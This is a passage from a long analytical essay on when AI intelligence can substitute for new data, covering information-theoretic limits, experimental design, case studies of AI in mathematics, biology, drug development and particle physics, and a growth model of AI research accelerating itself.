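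The claim about σ is right only for human labor. If robots took over nearly everything people do, the author expects that something like energy would limit output instead. Hassler and colleagues' annual σ for energy is far below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for tasks. A shortage of energy could therefore limit output more tightly than a shortage of workers does now, at least until people built more power plants or found ways to use less energy.

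### Telling a real route from a hoped-for one

A commenter on *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* asked how anyone could be confident that there are no ways to speed up or avoid most of Amodei's bottlenecks. Nobody can be, but to include such a way in an estimate, the estimator needs a date for it and a probability that it will work.

The best evidence for a substitute test is that it predicts the results of the test it would replace, on cases its designers didn't use. Sometimes old records can supply those cases. If a test on cells could pick out which of a hundred past drugs had harmed patients, researchers would learn a lot without a new trial. If no records exist, they have to run slow trials to check whether the substitute can replace them.

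The evidence needed to estimate when a fixed input could be replaced depends on the input. Engineers have built particle accelerators before, so a bigger one is a realistic option, and when it would be ready depends mostly on money and construction. Faster clinical trials depend on regulators. They moved quickly on the COVID vaccines, but that is weak evidence of how fast they would move outside an emergency.

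A lack of past progress is weak evidence against a route if nobody had much reason to look for it. Fuel efficiency hardly improved for 24 years before the oil shock, and someone who projected that trend in 1973 would have been badly wrong. A lack of progress after years of high prices and serious effort would be much stronger evidence.

The estimate can then include the uncertainty and the delay. Suppose a laboratory is about to begin the twelve-round project, and a one-month test might replace the six-month one. Developing and validating the new test will take three years, with a 40% chance of success. Meanwhile the laboratory completes six rounds with the old test. If the new test works, the other six rounds take half a year, and the project ends after three and a half years. If it fails, the project takes the full six. The expected length is 0.4 × 3.5 + 0.6 × 6, or five years, whereas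 assuming that the test already existed would give one year. The next project of the same kind has an expected length of four years, because the new test, if it works, is ready from the start.

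## Working out when intelligence can replace new data

Faster tests shorten the wait for data, but better thinking can sometimes make a test unnecessary by answering the question from existing results. People who disagree about the return to intelligence often disagree about how common such questions are, and that dispute is older than today's AI.

### Two essays from 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues in *That Alien Message* (2008) that people learn only a tiny part of what they could from their observations. He imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has Einstein's potential. One night, the stars begin to change, one each second. Each gets either brighter or dimmer, so each change carries one bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

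After about seven weeks, the stars have sent a grid of some four million bits. Over the next ten years, physicists and cryptographers narrow the possibilities to two main theories, that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or that it is a cellular automaton, a pattern that evolves by simple rules. Then a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits show that the five-dimensional theory is better. By the fifth grid, the researchers can predict almost everything they receive.

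Yudkowsky argues that people not much cleverer than us could learn the physics of another universe from a few pictures, so a far better mind would need much less data. He claims that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as the hypothesis it considered most likely. He accepts that finite data limits what anyone can deduce, but he thinks people wrongly assume that the limit must be close to what they are used to.

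Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, took the opposite side in *Thinkism*, on his blog The Technium (2008). "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He imagines an AI smarter than any person appearing in February 2045 and predicts that not much would happen the next day. He argues that nobody could discover how the body ages by reading all the published research, and that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations would help, but researchers would have to check them against real cells, at the speed those cells live. Kelly still expects AI to speed up science and to ask questions that no person would.

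Sosin's view is closer to Kelly's, since he argues that reasoning can't supply missing facts about complex systems. According to Sébastien's *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*, a short summary of Sosin's 2026 essay *Maybe Intelligence Ain't All That*, Sosin writes that nothing smaller than the universe could simulate it perfectly. He concludes that discovery about complex systems proceeds at the pace of real-world trials, though he still expects AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution did.

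The arguments conflict less than they seem to. In Yudkowsky's story, ten years of thought narrowed the possibilities to two theories, and two minutes of new data decided between them. The story is fiction, and he chose a message whose rules physicists could find. His claim about the apple concerns thinking of a hypothesis, while Kelly's argument is mostly about testing one. Kelly goes too far in saying that physicists without a collider would learn nothing new, since they could still find mistakes in old analyses or work out consequences that nobody had noticed. Sosin's remark about the universe rules out only perfect simulation, but engineers can design safe bridges with models that leave out nearly everything about the atoms in the steel.

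### What analysis can't add

Information theory gives the exact limit. Let W be some fact about the world, D the data, and R the result of an analysis that uses only D. Then

I(W; R) ≤ I(W; D)

By the data-processing inequality, no analysis can contain more information about the world than the data it started from, however clever the analyst is. Information here means mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

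Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a disease, and a test gives the right answer 90% of the time. Before the test, a doctor is uncertain by one bit about each patient. The result removes 0.53 bits on average, and interpreting it more cleverly can't remove more. A second, equally accurate independent test would bring the total to 0.74. The doctor might learn something from the patient's age, but age is additional data. D has to include everything the analyst already knows, which for an experienced scientist is a great deal.

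The inequality also clarifies Yudkowsky's example. General relativity's prediction for a falling apple differs from Newton's by roughly a billionth at most. Over a fall of one meter, that is about a nanometer, while a single webcam pixel covers about a millimeter. The apple's motion in those frames therefore can't show that Einstein's theory is more accurate than Newton's. An ideal reasoner could still think of both theories and know what to measure next, which would be very useful.

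The limit doesn't account for how hard an analysis is. The product of two 300-digit primes determines both primes, but nobody has enough computing power to recover them. Under the inequality, anyone who has the product already has the answer. Mathematics is the extreme case, because the axioms imply every theorem that anyone could prove from them. Intelligence can help wherever the data imply more than people have worked out, but when the existing data don't determine the answer, only new data can help.

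### What the limit leaves open

Analysts can often learn more from the data they have by using a better method. To estimate the center of measurements that follow a bell curve, an analyst who uses the median needs about 57% more measurements than one who uses the mean to reach the same precision. Switching from the median to the mean therefore improves precision as much as adding about 57 measurements for every hundred, without collecting any new data. But no unbiased method is more precise than the mean on such data, so an analyst who already uses it can't improve the estimate this way.

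Combining scattered results can also produce an answer. Some medical papers had reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Others, which didn't cite them, had reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, have unusually viscous blood. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson connected the two findings and suggested fish oil as a treatment. A small trial in 1989 found that it helped some patients. Swanson got the idea by reading, but researchers still needed the trial to find out whether it worked.

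Known laws can have consequences that nobody has calculated. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's laws and the irregular motion of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune on the first night they looked, so his calculation saved them a long search of the sky.

Better hypotheses and better experiments reduce the amount of data a project needs. If one candidate drug in a hundred works, researchers test a hundred on average to find one that does. If better reasoning raises the odds to one in ten, they test ten. A well-designed experiment can save even more.

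### One faulty item among 1,024

Suppose exactly one of 1,024 items is faulty, and a test can examine either one item or a mixture of samples from many. Testing items one at a time can take 1,023 tests. (The last item needs none, because it must be the faulty one if all the others are sound.)

Ten tests are enough if the tester pools the samples. The tester numbers the items from 0 to 1,023 and writes each number as ten binary digits. The first pool contains every item whose first digit is 1, the second every item whose second digit is 1, and so on. A pool tests positive if the faulty item's number has a 1 in that position and negative if it has a 0, so the ten results give the number in binary. If item 5 (0000000101 in binary) is faulty, only the eighth and tenth pools test positive.

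No pool depends on the result of another, so all ten tests can run at once. The table shows how long each method takes if a test takes a week.

| Method | Tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One item at a time, in sequence | Up to 1,023 | Up to 20 years |
| Every item separately, at once | 1,023 | One week |
| Test half, then half of what remains, and so on | 10 | Ten weeks |
| Ten pools at once | 10 | One week |

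The pools raise the efficiency of laboratory work, which the last section called E, about a hundredfold. More intelligence can't raise it further, because ten tests is the minimum. Nine yes-or-no answers can form only 512 patterns, so some of the 1,024 items would have to share one. Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* gives the general rule that one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Testing a pool of half the items provides a full bit, while testing a single item provides only about 0.01 bits, because its result is almost certain to be negative.

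This suggests a way to measure how much room there is for better experimental design:

room for improvement = tests used now ÷ fewest tests that could settle the question

The ratio is about 100 for a laboratory that tests items one by one, but only 1 for a laboratory that already pools them, where a smarter designer would add nothing on this task.

The example depends on ideal conditions. If two items are faulty, there are 523,776 possible pairs, so finding the right one takes at least 19 tests, and the binary pools would give an ambiguous answer. If each test is wrong one time in ten, it provides only 0.53 bits, and finding a single faulty item reliably takes about 19 tests or more. Mixing hundreds of samples may also dilute the signal too much for the test to detect. The number of tests needed in practice is therefore usually higher than a count of the possibilities suggests.

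### Why a better drug needs a smaller trial

In a clinical trial, chance makes it hard to tell a small benefit from none. Researchers usually choose the size of a trial so that a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference (5% significance) and a drug with the expected effect has an 80% chance of showing it (80% power). If p₁ is the death rate without the drug and p₂ the rate with it, the number of patients in each arm, or group, is about

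n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

This is the version for death rates of the earlier rule of thumb for survival times. When 10% of untreated patients die, it gives:

| Deaths with the drug | Patients per arm |
|---|---|
| 9% | 13,500 |
| 8% | 3,200 |
| 7% | 1,350 |
| 5% | 430 |
| 2% | 130 |

A trial of a drug that halves deaths needs about a thirtieth as many patients as a trial of one that prevents a tenth of them. The trial can be smaller because the drug is better, without any cleverer analysis. Finding the better drug might take a better understanding of the disease or many failed candidates. If it takes many candidates, the data collected in earlier experiments offset some of the reduction in the final trial.

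Better trial design can reduce the number of patients needed to test the same drug. Suppose the drug prevents a tenth of deaths in every kind of patient. In a group where 40% would otherwise die, it lowers the rate to 36%, and the trial needs about 2,300 patients per arm instead of 13,500. Researchers then have to judge whether the result also applies to healthier patients.

A powerful drug doesn't reduce the data needed to find rare harms. A trial with 430 treated patients would be enough to show whether such a drug prevents deaths, but if none of them suffers a certain side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one patient in 140. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence takes about 3,000 patients without a single case.

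### Cloud laws

Smith proposes on Noahpinion that there are "cloud laws", patterns too diffuse for people to grasp. Finding one would be a large return to intelligence, but it would take much more data than finding a simple law.

Suppose an outcome depends on just one of 20 yes-or-no factors, and researchers don't know which. There are 20 possible rules, and five well-designed experiments can identify the right one by the same method as the pools. Now suppose the outcome can depend on any combination of the 20 factors. There are about a million combinations, and each could have its own outcome, so learning the whole rule takes about a million observations. If the combinations had nothing to do with one another, intelligence could not reduce that number. Most real patterns probably lie between these cases, because similar situations usually turn out similarly.

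Language, Smith's main example, fits this account. Models learned to write from trillions of words that people had already produced for other reasons, and few other subjects have such a record. Smith suggests that economies might follow cloud laws, but 200 countries with quarterly statistics for 75 years would provide only 60,000 observations, many of them near-duplicates because countries boom and slump together. Plasma, another of his candidates, is more promising because laboratories can make more of it and measure it again.

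Smith also requires that technology can exploit these regularities, so an AI would have to know what causes what. Records alone may not show that. If firms that adopt a technology grow faster, either the technology helps them or growing firms are more likely to adopt it. When both explanations predict exactly the same records, the data-processing inequality implies that no analysis of the records can show which is right. To find out, somebody has to change something deliberately and watch the result. In Smith's AI-assisted refinery, for example, the plant tries the changes that the AI suggests, and he expects many of them to fail.

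Some patterns are too complex to explain, but finding them takes no new data. A commenter on *davidmanheim's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, points out that certain facts about chess follow from the entire tree of possible games. These facts probably have no short explanation, even for an arbitrarily intelligent player. But the rules of chess are known, so a computer can find such facts by playing out the possibilities. Turbulence, which Smith also lists, resembles chess because physicists know the equations for how fluids move, while economists have nothing comparable.

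Where a cloud law does depend on observation, intelligence and data are complements. A person looking for a simple equation gains little from the millionth measurement, but an AI system that can use all the measurements could gain a lot from it. Better AI would then make laboratories want more data.

### Judging a particular field

How far thinking can replace experiments in a field depends first on whether existing data already imply the answer. If the leading theories all make the same predictions about the existing data, more thought about those data won't show which theory is right. In Yudkowsky's story, teachers sometimes show brilliant students only the first 32 of the grid's 256 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the rest. A researcher could similarly give an AI only what scientists knew before some discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself. The result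 must not appear in the AI's training data, which is difficult to ensure for models trained on much of the internet.

The next question is whether researchers know the system's rules and have enough computing power to simulate it. Simulation is especially valuable for AI because it lets the AI practice. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says AI has overtaken the best people within a few years wherever it could check its answers and practice thousands of times. Patel's examples are programming contests and well-defined mathematical problems, where the check is exact. But a simulated cell is only as accurate as the biology its builders put into it, so practicing on it can teach an AI the simulator's mistakes. Kelly is right that researchers have to validate such models in calendar time,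 but a validated model may then replace thousands of later experiments of the same kind.

The potential saving also depends on how much researchers learn from each experiment. If they nearly always get the result they expected, they learn little from each one, and choosing better experiments could save many of them. If they already choose experiments with two about equally likely outcomes, the remaining saving is small unless they can find an experiment with more possible outcomes, such as one that measures many genes at once.

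The last thing to check is whether the experiments have to run in sequence, as they do when each one physically produces something the next one needs. Testing half the items, then half of the remainder, and so on takes ten weeks only because of the method, since testing the pools at the same time takes one week.

The answers can then help estimate how long a project would take. In the earlier ten-year project, thinking took two years and everything else took eight, so infinitely fast thought alone would shorten it to eight years. Suppose all eight years go to experiments run in sequence, and choosing them better could settle the question with a quarter as many. The project would then take two years, a fivefold speedup. If the information limit ruled out any design with fewer than half of today's experiments, the project would take at least four years.

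## Checking the answer against mathematics, biology and physics

If the method works, it should find that intelligence has its highest return in fields where people already have the information they need to answer a question, and a lower return where each answer takes new data and a long wait. Mathematics needs no new data, and predicting a protein's shape relies on data that laboratories have already collected. But a new drug needs new trials in patients, and particle physics may need a new machine.

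### Mathematics

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, found by an unreleased system, that it can. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to The Week's *Proof*, 10,000 AI agents found the answer in 88 hours, about a century of continuous work for one agent.

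On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nearly all the results reportedly came from one agent answering one prompt, but Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating this claim as unverified until other people can run the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

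The three-hour figure leaves out the failures. If each of the 4,000 problems took three hours, that comes to about 32 hours for each of the 372 families, which is still far less than a mathematician's year. OpenAI put the total token cost of ten earlier proofs at roughly $2,000, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts because a sign error in one also invalidated the other two. OpenAI revised 14 more. About 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 manuscripts in number theory,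 his own field, and found seven of them relevant and only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

A Lean proof doesn't settle everything either. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the computer didn't check the argument that mathematicians spent weeks reading. In late October OpenAI also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It has shared the 1,147-page proof only with a committee of five physicists, so nobody else can check it.

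The most thoroughly checked result came from a different company. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a conventional paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed full confidence in the proof a day later. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, several independent programs had accepted its steps, and two more had confirmed that the theorem was the standard statement of the hypothesis and not an easier one.

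The Clay Institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require that a proof be published, that at least two years pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it.

### Whether checking has become the scarce input

Once a proof is written in Lean, checking its logic takes minutes. For the Riemann Hypothesis, two of the checkers needed about 28 minutes and 3 minutes, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Getting a proof into Lean takes longer. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that formalizing and verifying the Navier–Stokes proof took 17 hours, about a sixth of the total time. Where no Lean proof exists, as for more than half of the main October results, specialists have to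 read the argument.

Understanding a proof takes the most effort. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians say they believe the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof but have learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thinks it could help the field after some serious rewriting. Levent Alpöge admits that he released a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that his work with AI had produced over 250,000 pages.

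If a specialist needs a week to read one manuscript, one person would need about 14 years to read the 719 that remain from October. Producing them took perhaps 12,000 hours of computing, which a data center can spread over many machines.

The return to intelligence in mathematics depends on what counts as output. It's very high if output means proved theorems, since little else is scarce, but what mathematicians understand also depends on their reading time, a complement that hardly grows. AI may loosen this limit by writing better explanations, much as the software company in He and colleagues' study moved code review to machines. AI systems can also build on formal theorems that no person understands, in which case human understanding would limit only the mathematics that people want to use or enjoy themselves.

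The other difficulty is knowing what would have happened without AI. Mathematicians expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem solved. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on it for months, also with an OpenAI model. They say that OpenAI's proof drew on their unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. If people were a few months from the answer, the AI's marginal contribution was to produce it those few months sooner.

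The gain from AI may be bigger for the Riemann Hypothesis, depending on whether an earlier draft proof holds up. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written the 900-page draft without AI and shared it with colleagues months before the AI proof. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, AI brought the result forward by months, at most a year or two. If it fails, AI may have brought the result forward by decades, because the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

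### Protein structure

Protein structure is the best-known case of AI replacing experiments. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape could take a laboratory months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a system built by Google DeepMind, predicted shapes from amino acid sequences about as accurately as many experiments measure them.

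AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had deposited since 1971 in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. At the commonly used figure of $100,000 a structure, those data cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold also compared each protein with related proteins from other species for clues about which of its parts touch. By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had published over 200 million predicted structures, about 1,200 for each one AlphaFold had learned from. They rated about 35% of the predictions as highly accurate and another 45% as good enough for many uses.

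AlphaFold's success supports Smith's argument about "cloud laws", since physicists had tried for decades to calculate how proteins fold from simpler principles. It also supports Sosin's argument, because decades of measurement had produced enough data for the model to interpolate, and AlphaFold is weaker on proteins with few known relatives.

Later models have shifted the shortage toward laboratory measurements. AlphaFold 3 (2024) predicted how proteins fit together with DNA and small molecules. Boltz-2, an open model released in 2025, predicts how strongly a candidate drug binds to its target, and its developers needed millions of binding measurements to train it. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude sped up more than 30 such models about fourfold in under four weeks. Anthropic had earlier let Claude spend up to $10,000 on computing for each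 target when designing new proteins, and a fourfold speedup would cut that to about $2,500. The same announcement includes an offer of laboratory tests for over 5,000 designs, because nobody knows whether a designed protein works until someone makes and tests it.

### The enzyme system

The next case also starts from stored data, but its value depends on later experiments. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reports the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. Scientists first noticed CRISPR, the bacterial defense system they later turned into a gene-editing tool, as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA. Anthropic had its agents look for similar oddities.

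About 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found over 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 for closer study, work that Anthropic says would take an expert weeks or months. One agent noticed that some viruses that infect bacteria have short repeats next to the genes for a known enzyme and an unknown protein. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that people did all the laboratory work, that other scientists had not yet reviewed the results, and that the system's function is unknown. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing".

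Anthropic says its scientists gave only high-level direction, but a University of Copenhagen scientist disputes how independent the discovery was. He says in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that his group had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the group's work.

If Claude drew on what the group had told it, the result is better evidence of AI's ability to retrieve human work than of its ability to discover. If it did not, the pattern was already in the database and two teams found it separately. That is plausible, since a Stanford team independently described a comparable but distinct system. Repeating the search with a model trained only on data from before the group began sharing this information would help show which happened.

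Under either account, AI's marginal contribution to the discovery is how much sooner the finding came, and that time is shorter because another group was already doing matching work. The agents' 21 hours went only into searching for a promising system. Finding out what the system does is likely to take much longer.

### Amodei's estimate for biology

Anthropic's search tests a prediction Amodei made in 2024. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries made about once a year, usually new tools for measuring or changing living things. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years.

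He gives three signs that intelligence is what limits these discoveries. The first is that the same few people make them repeatedly, though this could also reflect the money and equipment that follow success. The second is that scientists could often have made them years earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. The third is that successful projects are often small and unpromising at first, which suggests that ingenuity matters more than resources.

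The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Biologists recognized in 2005 that the DNA between the repeats came from viruses, and they could do so only because others had by then sequenced enough viral genomes. An experiment published in 2011 revealed a piece of RNA that the editing tool depends on. So some of the 25 years was spent waiting for data, and a much cleverer biologist in 1990 could not have skipped that wait. Using this sign properly means listing, for each discovery, the date when the last necessary fact became available, and counting only the delay after that.

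The third sign is subject to selection bias. If thousands of small projects start each year and three succeed spectacularly, the winners will look scrappy and ingenious even if they succeeded by luck. To tell luck from skill, we would also need data on the small projects that failed.

Even if discoveries come ten times as often, overall progress may speed up by less. If discoveries drive half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace, overall progress is 5.5 times as fast. Amodei avoids this reduction by assuming that nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from the major discoveries.

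He stops short of estimating a hundredfold speedup, because a century of progress in one year would require many things to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new instruments.

His forecast is about AI much more capable than any that existed in 2024, so ordinary progress in biology today doesn't refute it. The forecast would be easy to test once such AI exists. If major discoveries arrive at random, at an average of ten a year, the chance of seeing two or fewer in a year is only about 0.3%. But biologists may take years to recognize which discoveries were major, as they did with CRISPR.

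### AI-designed drugs and automated laboratories

Drugs are a harder test because they have to work in people. The trade association BIO counted clinical programs from 2011 to 2020, and *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) did the same for molecules discovered with AI up to the end of 2023.

| Stage | Average time | All drugs that passed | AI-discovered molecules that passed |
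|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I, mainly safety | 2.3 years | 52% | 21 of 24 |
| Phase II, first test of benefit | 3.6 years | 29% | 4 of 10 |
| Phase III, large test of benefit | 3.3 years | 58% | Too few to count |
| Review by regulators | 1.3 years | 91% | Too few to count |

Multiplying the four rates for all drugs gives a 7.9% chance that a drug entering trials reaches patients. Replacing the first rate with 21 in 24 raises that chance to about 13%, so the same number of candidates would yield 1.7 times as many drugs. The four successes in phase II are weak evidence of a further gain, because ten ordinary drugs would do at least that well about a third of the time.

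These molecules seem better made than average, with fewer safety problems, but not much more likely to treat the disease. That fits the data AI learned from, since chemists have measured how millions of molecules behave, but far fewer experiments show which biological target matters in a patient. Companies may also have started with well-understood targets, which would inflate the phase I figure.

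The trials and the regulators' review still take 10.5 years on average. Mukunda writes in The Korea Times that intelligence may improve the hit rate in cancer research but can't get around experiments on living systems that take years to respond. Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease, is a good example. Insilico Medicine says that AI helped it get from choosing a target to a candidate molecule in about 18 months. In a trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained lung capacity over 12 weeks while those on a placebo lost some. But the trial had only 71 patients, and larger ones have to follow.

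If AI cuts the work before trials from five years to a year and a half, a drug's whole path shortens from 15.5 years to 12, or by 23%. Bigger savings have to come from the trials, either through drugs with larger effects, which can be tested on fewer patients, or through early signs that predict later outcomes.

Laboratories run by AI speed up the stage before trials. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and asking it to make a protein more cheaply. GPT-5 proposed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds, and robots tested them. The cost fell to about 40% below that of the best earlier method. That average of 6,000 tests a round is far more than a person would plan by hand, but each round still had to wait for the last, and the reactions take hours, while a mouse experiment would take months.

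Automation also shifts some of the difficulty to interpreting the results. In 2023 Berkeley's A-Lab reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days with hardly any human help. Other chemists reanalyzed the measurements and argued that the lab had misidentified many of its products and made nothing new. Experts took several months to decide what the robots had made.

### Particle physics

Particle physics has far more theories than it can test. Its main theory, the Standard Model, agrees with nearly all results from accelerators. It leaves out gravity and dark matter, so physicists expect to find something beyond it. Hundreds of proposals add new particles too heavy for current accelerators to make, and nearly all of them agree with the Standard Model at the energies those accelerators reach.

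The size of the disagreement explains why more thought doesn't help. If a new particle has mass M and a collision has energy E, in the same units, the particle typically changes the outcome by a fraction of about

deviation ≈ (E ÷ M)²

Chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of collisions, so detecting the deviation takes at least

collisions ≈ (M ÷ E)⁴

A particle whose mass is ten times the collision energy changes the outcome by 1%, and physicists need about 10,000 collisions of the right kind to detect the change. If the particle is twice as heavy, they need about 160,000. Doubling the collision energy as well would bring the number back to about 10,000.

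In December 2015, two detectors at the Large Hadron Collider recorded slightly more pairs of photons at one energy than expected. Physicists wrote about 500 papers to explain the excess within eight months, many proposing new particles. More data then showed that it had been a statistical accident. A superintelligence could have written better papers, but it couldn't have determined from the existing data which of them, if any, was right.

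Intelligence does help physicists get more out of each collision. In 2018 the teams running the collider's two largest experiments projected that its upgraded version would detect pairs of Higgs bosons with a significance of about four standard deviations. By 2025 they expected more than seven from the same planned amount of data, largely through better analysis, much of it machine learning. Since significance grows with the square root of the data, the improvement is equivalent to having about three times as many collisions. But by the formula above, three times the data extends the search to particles only about 30% heavier.

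The next big jump in energy requires a new machine. CERN, which runs the collider, hopes to build a 91-kilometer ring, which would start in the late 2040s but reach much higher energies only some decades later. Mukunda suspects that ideas have also become harder to find. He quotes Paul Dirac, who said in 1975 that second-rate physicists had once done first-rate work, while first-rate physicists now struggled to do second-rate work. Accelerators were still improving quickly in the period Dirac described, so scarce data can't be the whole explanation.

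### The fields side by side

| Field | New data needed | Waiting time | Measured gain | Present bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | None | Minutes to check a formal proof, far longer to understand it | 372 families of claimed results, at about three hours of computing for the average result | Mathematicians' reading time |
| Protein structure | Little for proteins with many known relatives | Minutes to hours of computing | About 1,200 predictions for each measured structure | Tests of what proteins bind and do |
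| Enzyme discovery | Laboratory tests of each lead | Hours to search, then months or years | A search of weeks or months done in 21 hours, by Anthropic's estimate | Experiments to find the function |
| Drug development | Trials in patients | About ten years | 1.7 times as many drugs per candidate, if the phase I gain holds | Knowing which targets matter, and trial time |
| Particle physics | More collisions, at higher energy | Years to decades | Projected, worth about three times the data | Accelerators |

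The fields rank roughly as the method predicts, but their gains are in different units, so we can't calculate ratios between them. Developers have also put more effort into training models on mathematics, partly because a computer can mark the answers, and nobody has spent comparable sums on teaching AI to choose drug targets. Part of the gap between mathematics and medicine may therefore come from this difference in effort, and could narrow if developers did more work on medicine. The ten years of trials and regulatory review would still remain until somebody changed the process.

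## Applying the method to AI research itself

A better AI model can help its developers build its successor, so the output of AI research is also an input to it. Drug research differs because a better drug doesn't help chemists think of the next one. While the size of the gain from more thinking is enough to estimate the return for drugs, an estimate for AI research also has to account for whether each gain makes the next one larger or smaller.

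### The condition for acceleration

The idea production function used in growth models can describe this case if software takes the place of ideas in general. Let S now stand for software efficiency, the amount of AI work that one chip can do, and let R be research effort:

growth rate of S = ν × R^λ ÷ S^β

Suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Software that is twice as efficient then runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R is proportional to S. Putting S in place of R gives

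growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ − β)

If λ exceeds β, software improves faster as it gets better. If the two are equal, it improves at a steady rate. If β is larger, progress slows but never stops.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the growth rate varies as S^0.2, so it rises by 15% with every doubling of efficiency. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured either exponent with confidence.

But AI research also needs experiments, and these use chips too. Suppose that thinking and experiments each have half the weight in research:

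R = (AI researchers)^0.5 × (experiments)^0.5

If scarce chips keep the number of experiments fixed, R grows only as the square root of S. The exponent becomes 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.4 = −0.1, so each doubling of efficiency slows progress by 7%. The table shows how long each doubling takes if the first takes a year.

| Doubling of S | Exponent 0.2 | Exponent 0 | Exponent −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
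| Fifth | 7 months | 1 year | 16 months |
| Tenth | 3 months | 1 year | 22 months |
| All ten together | 5.8 years | 10 years | 13.9 years |

With an exponent of 0.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take less than eight years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so something else would run short first and end the acceleration. With an exponent of −0.1, software still becomes a thousand times more efficient in 14 years, which would be extremely fast in most industries.

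### Yudkowsky, Chollet and the growth economists

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine much smarter than people could design even better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked how much ability an AI would gain by using its ability to improve itself. He called this the return on "cognitive reinvestment", and his main evidence that it doesn't fall steeply came from evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's within a few million years, and natural selection didn't need more and more time for each further gain.

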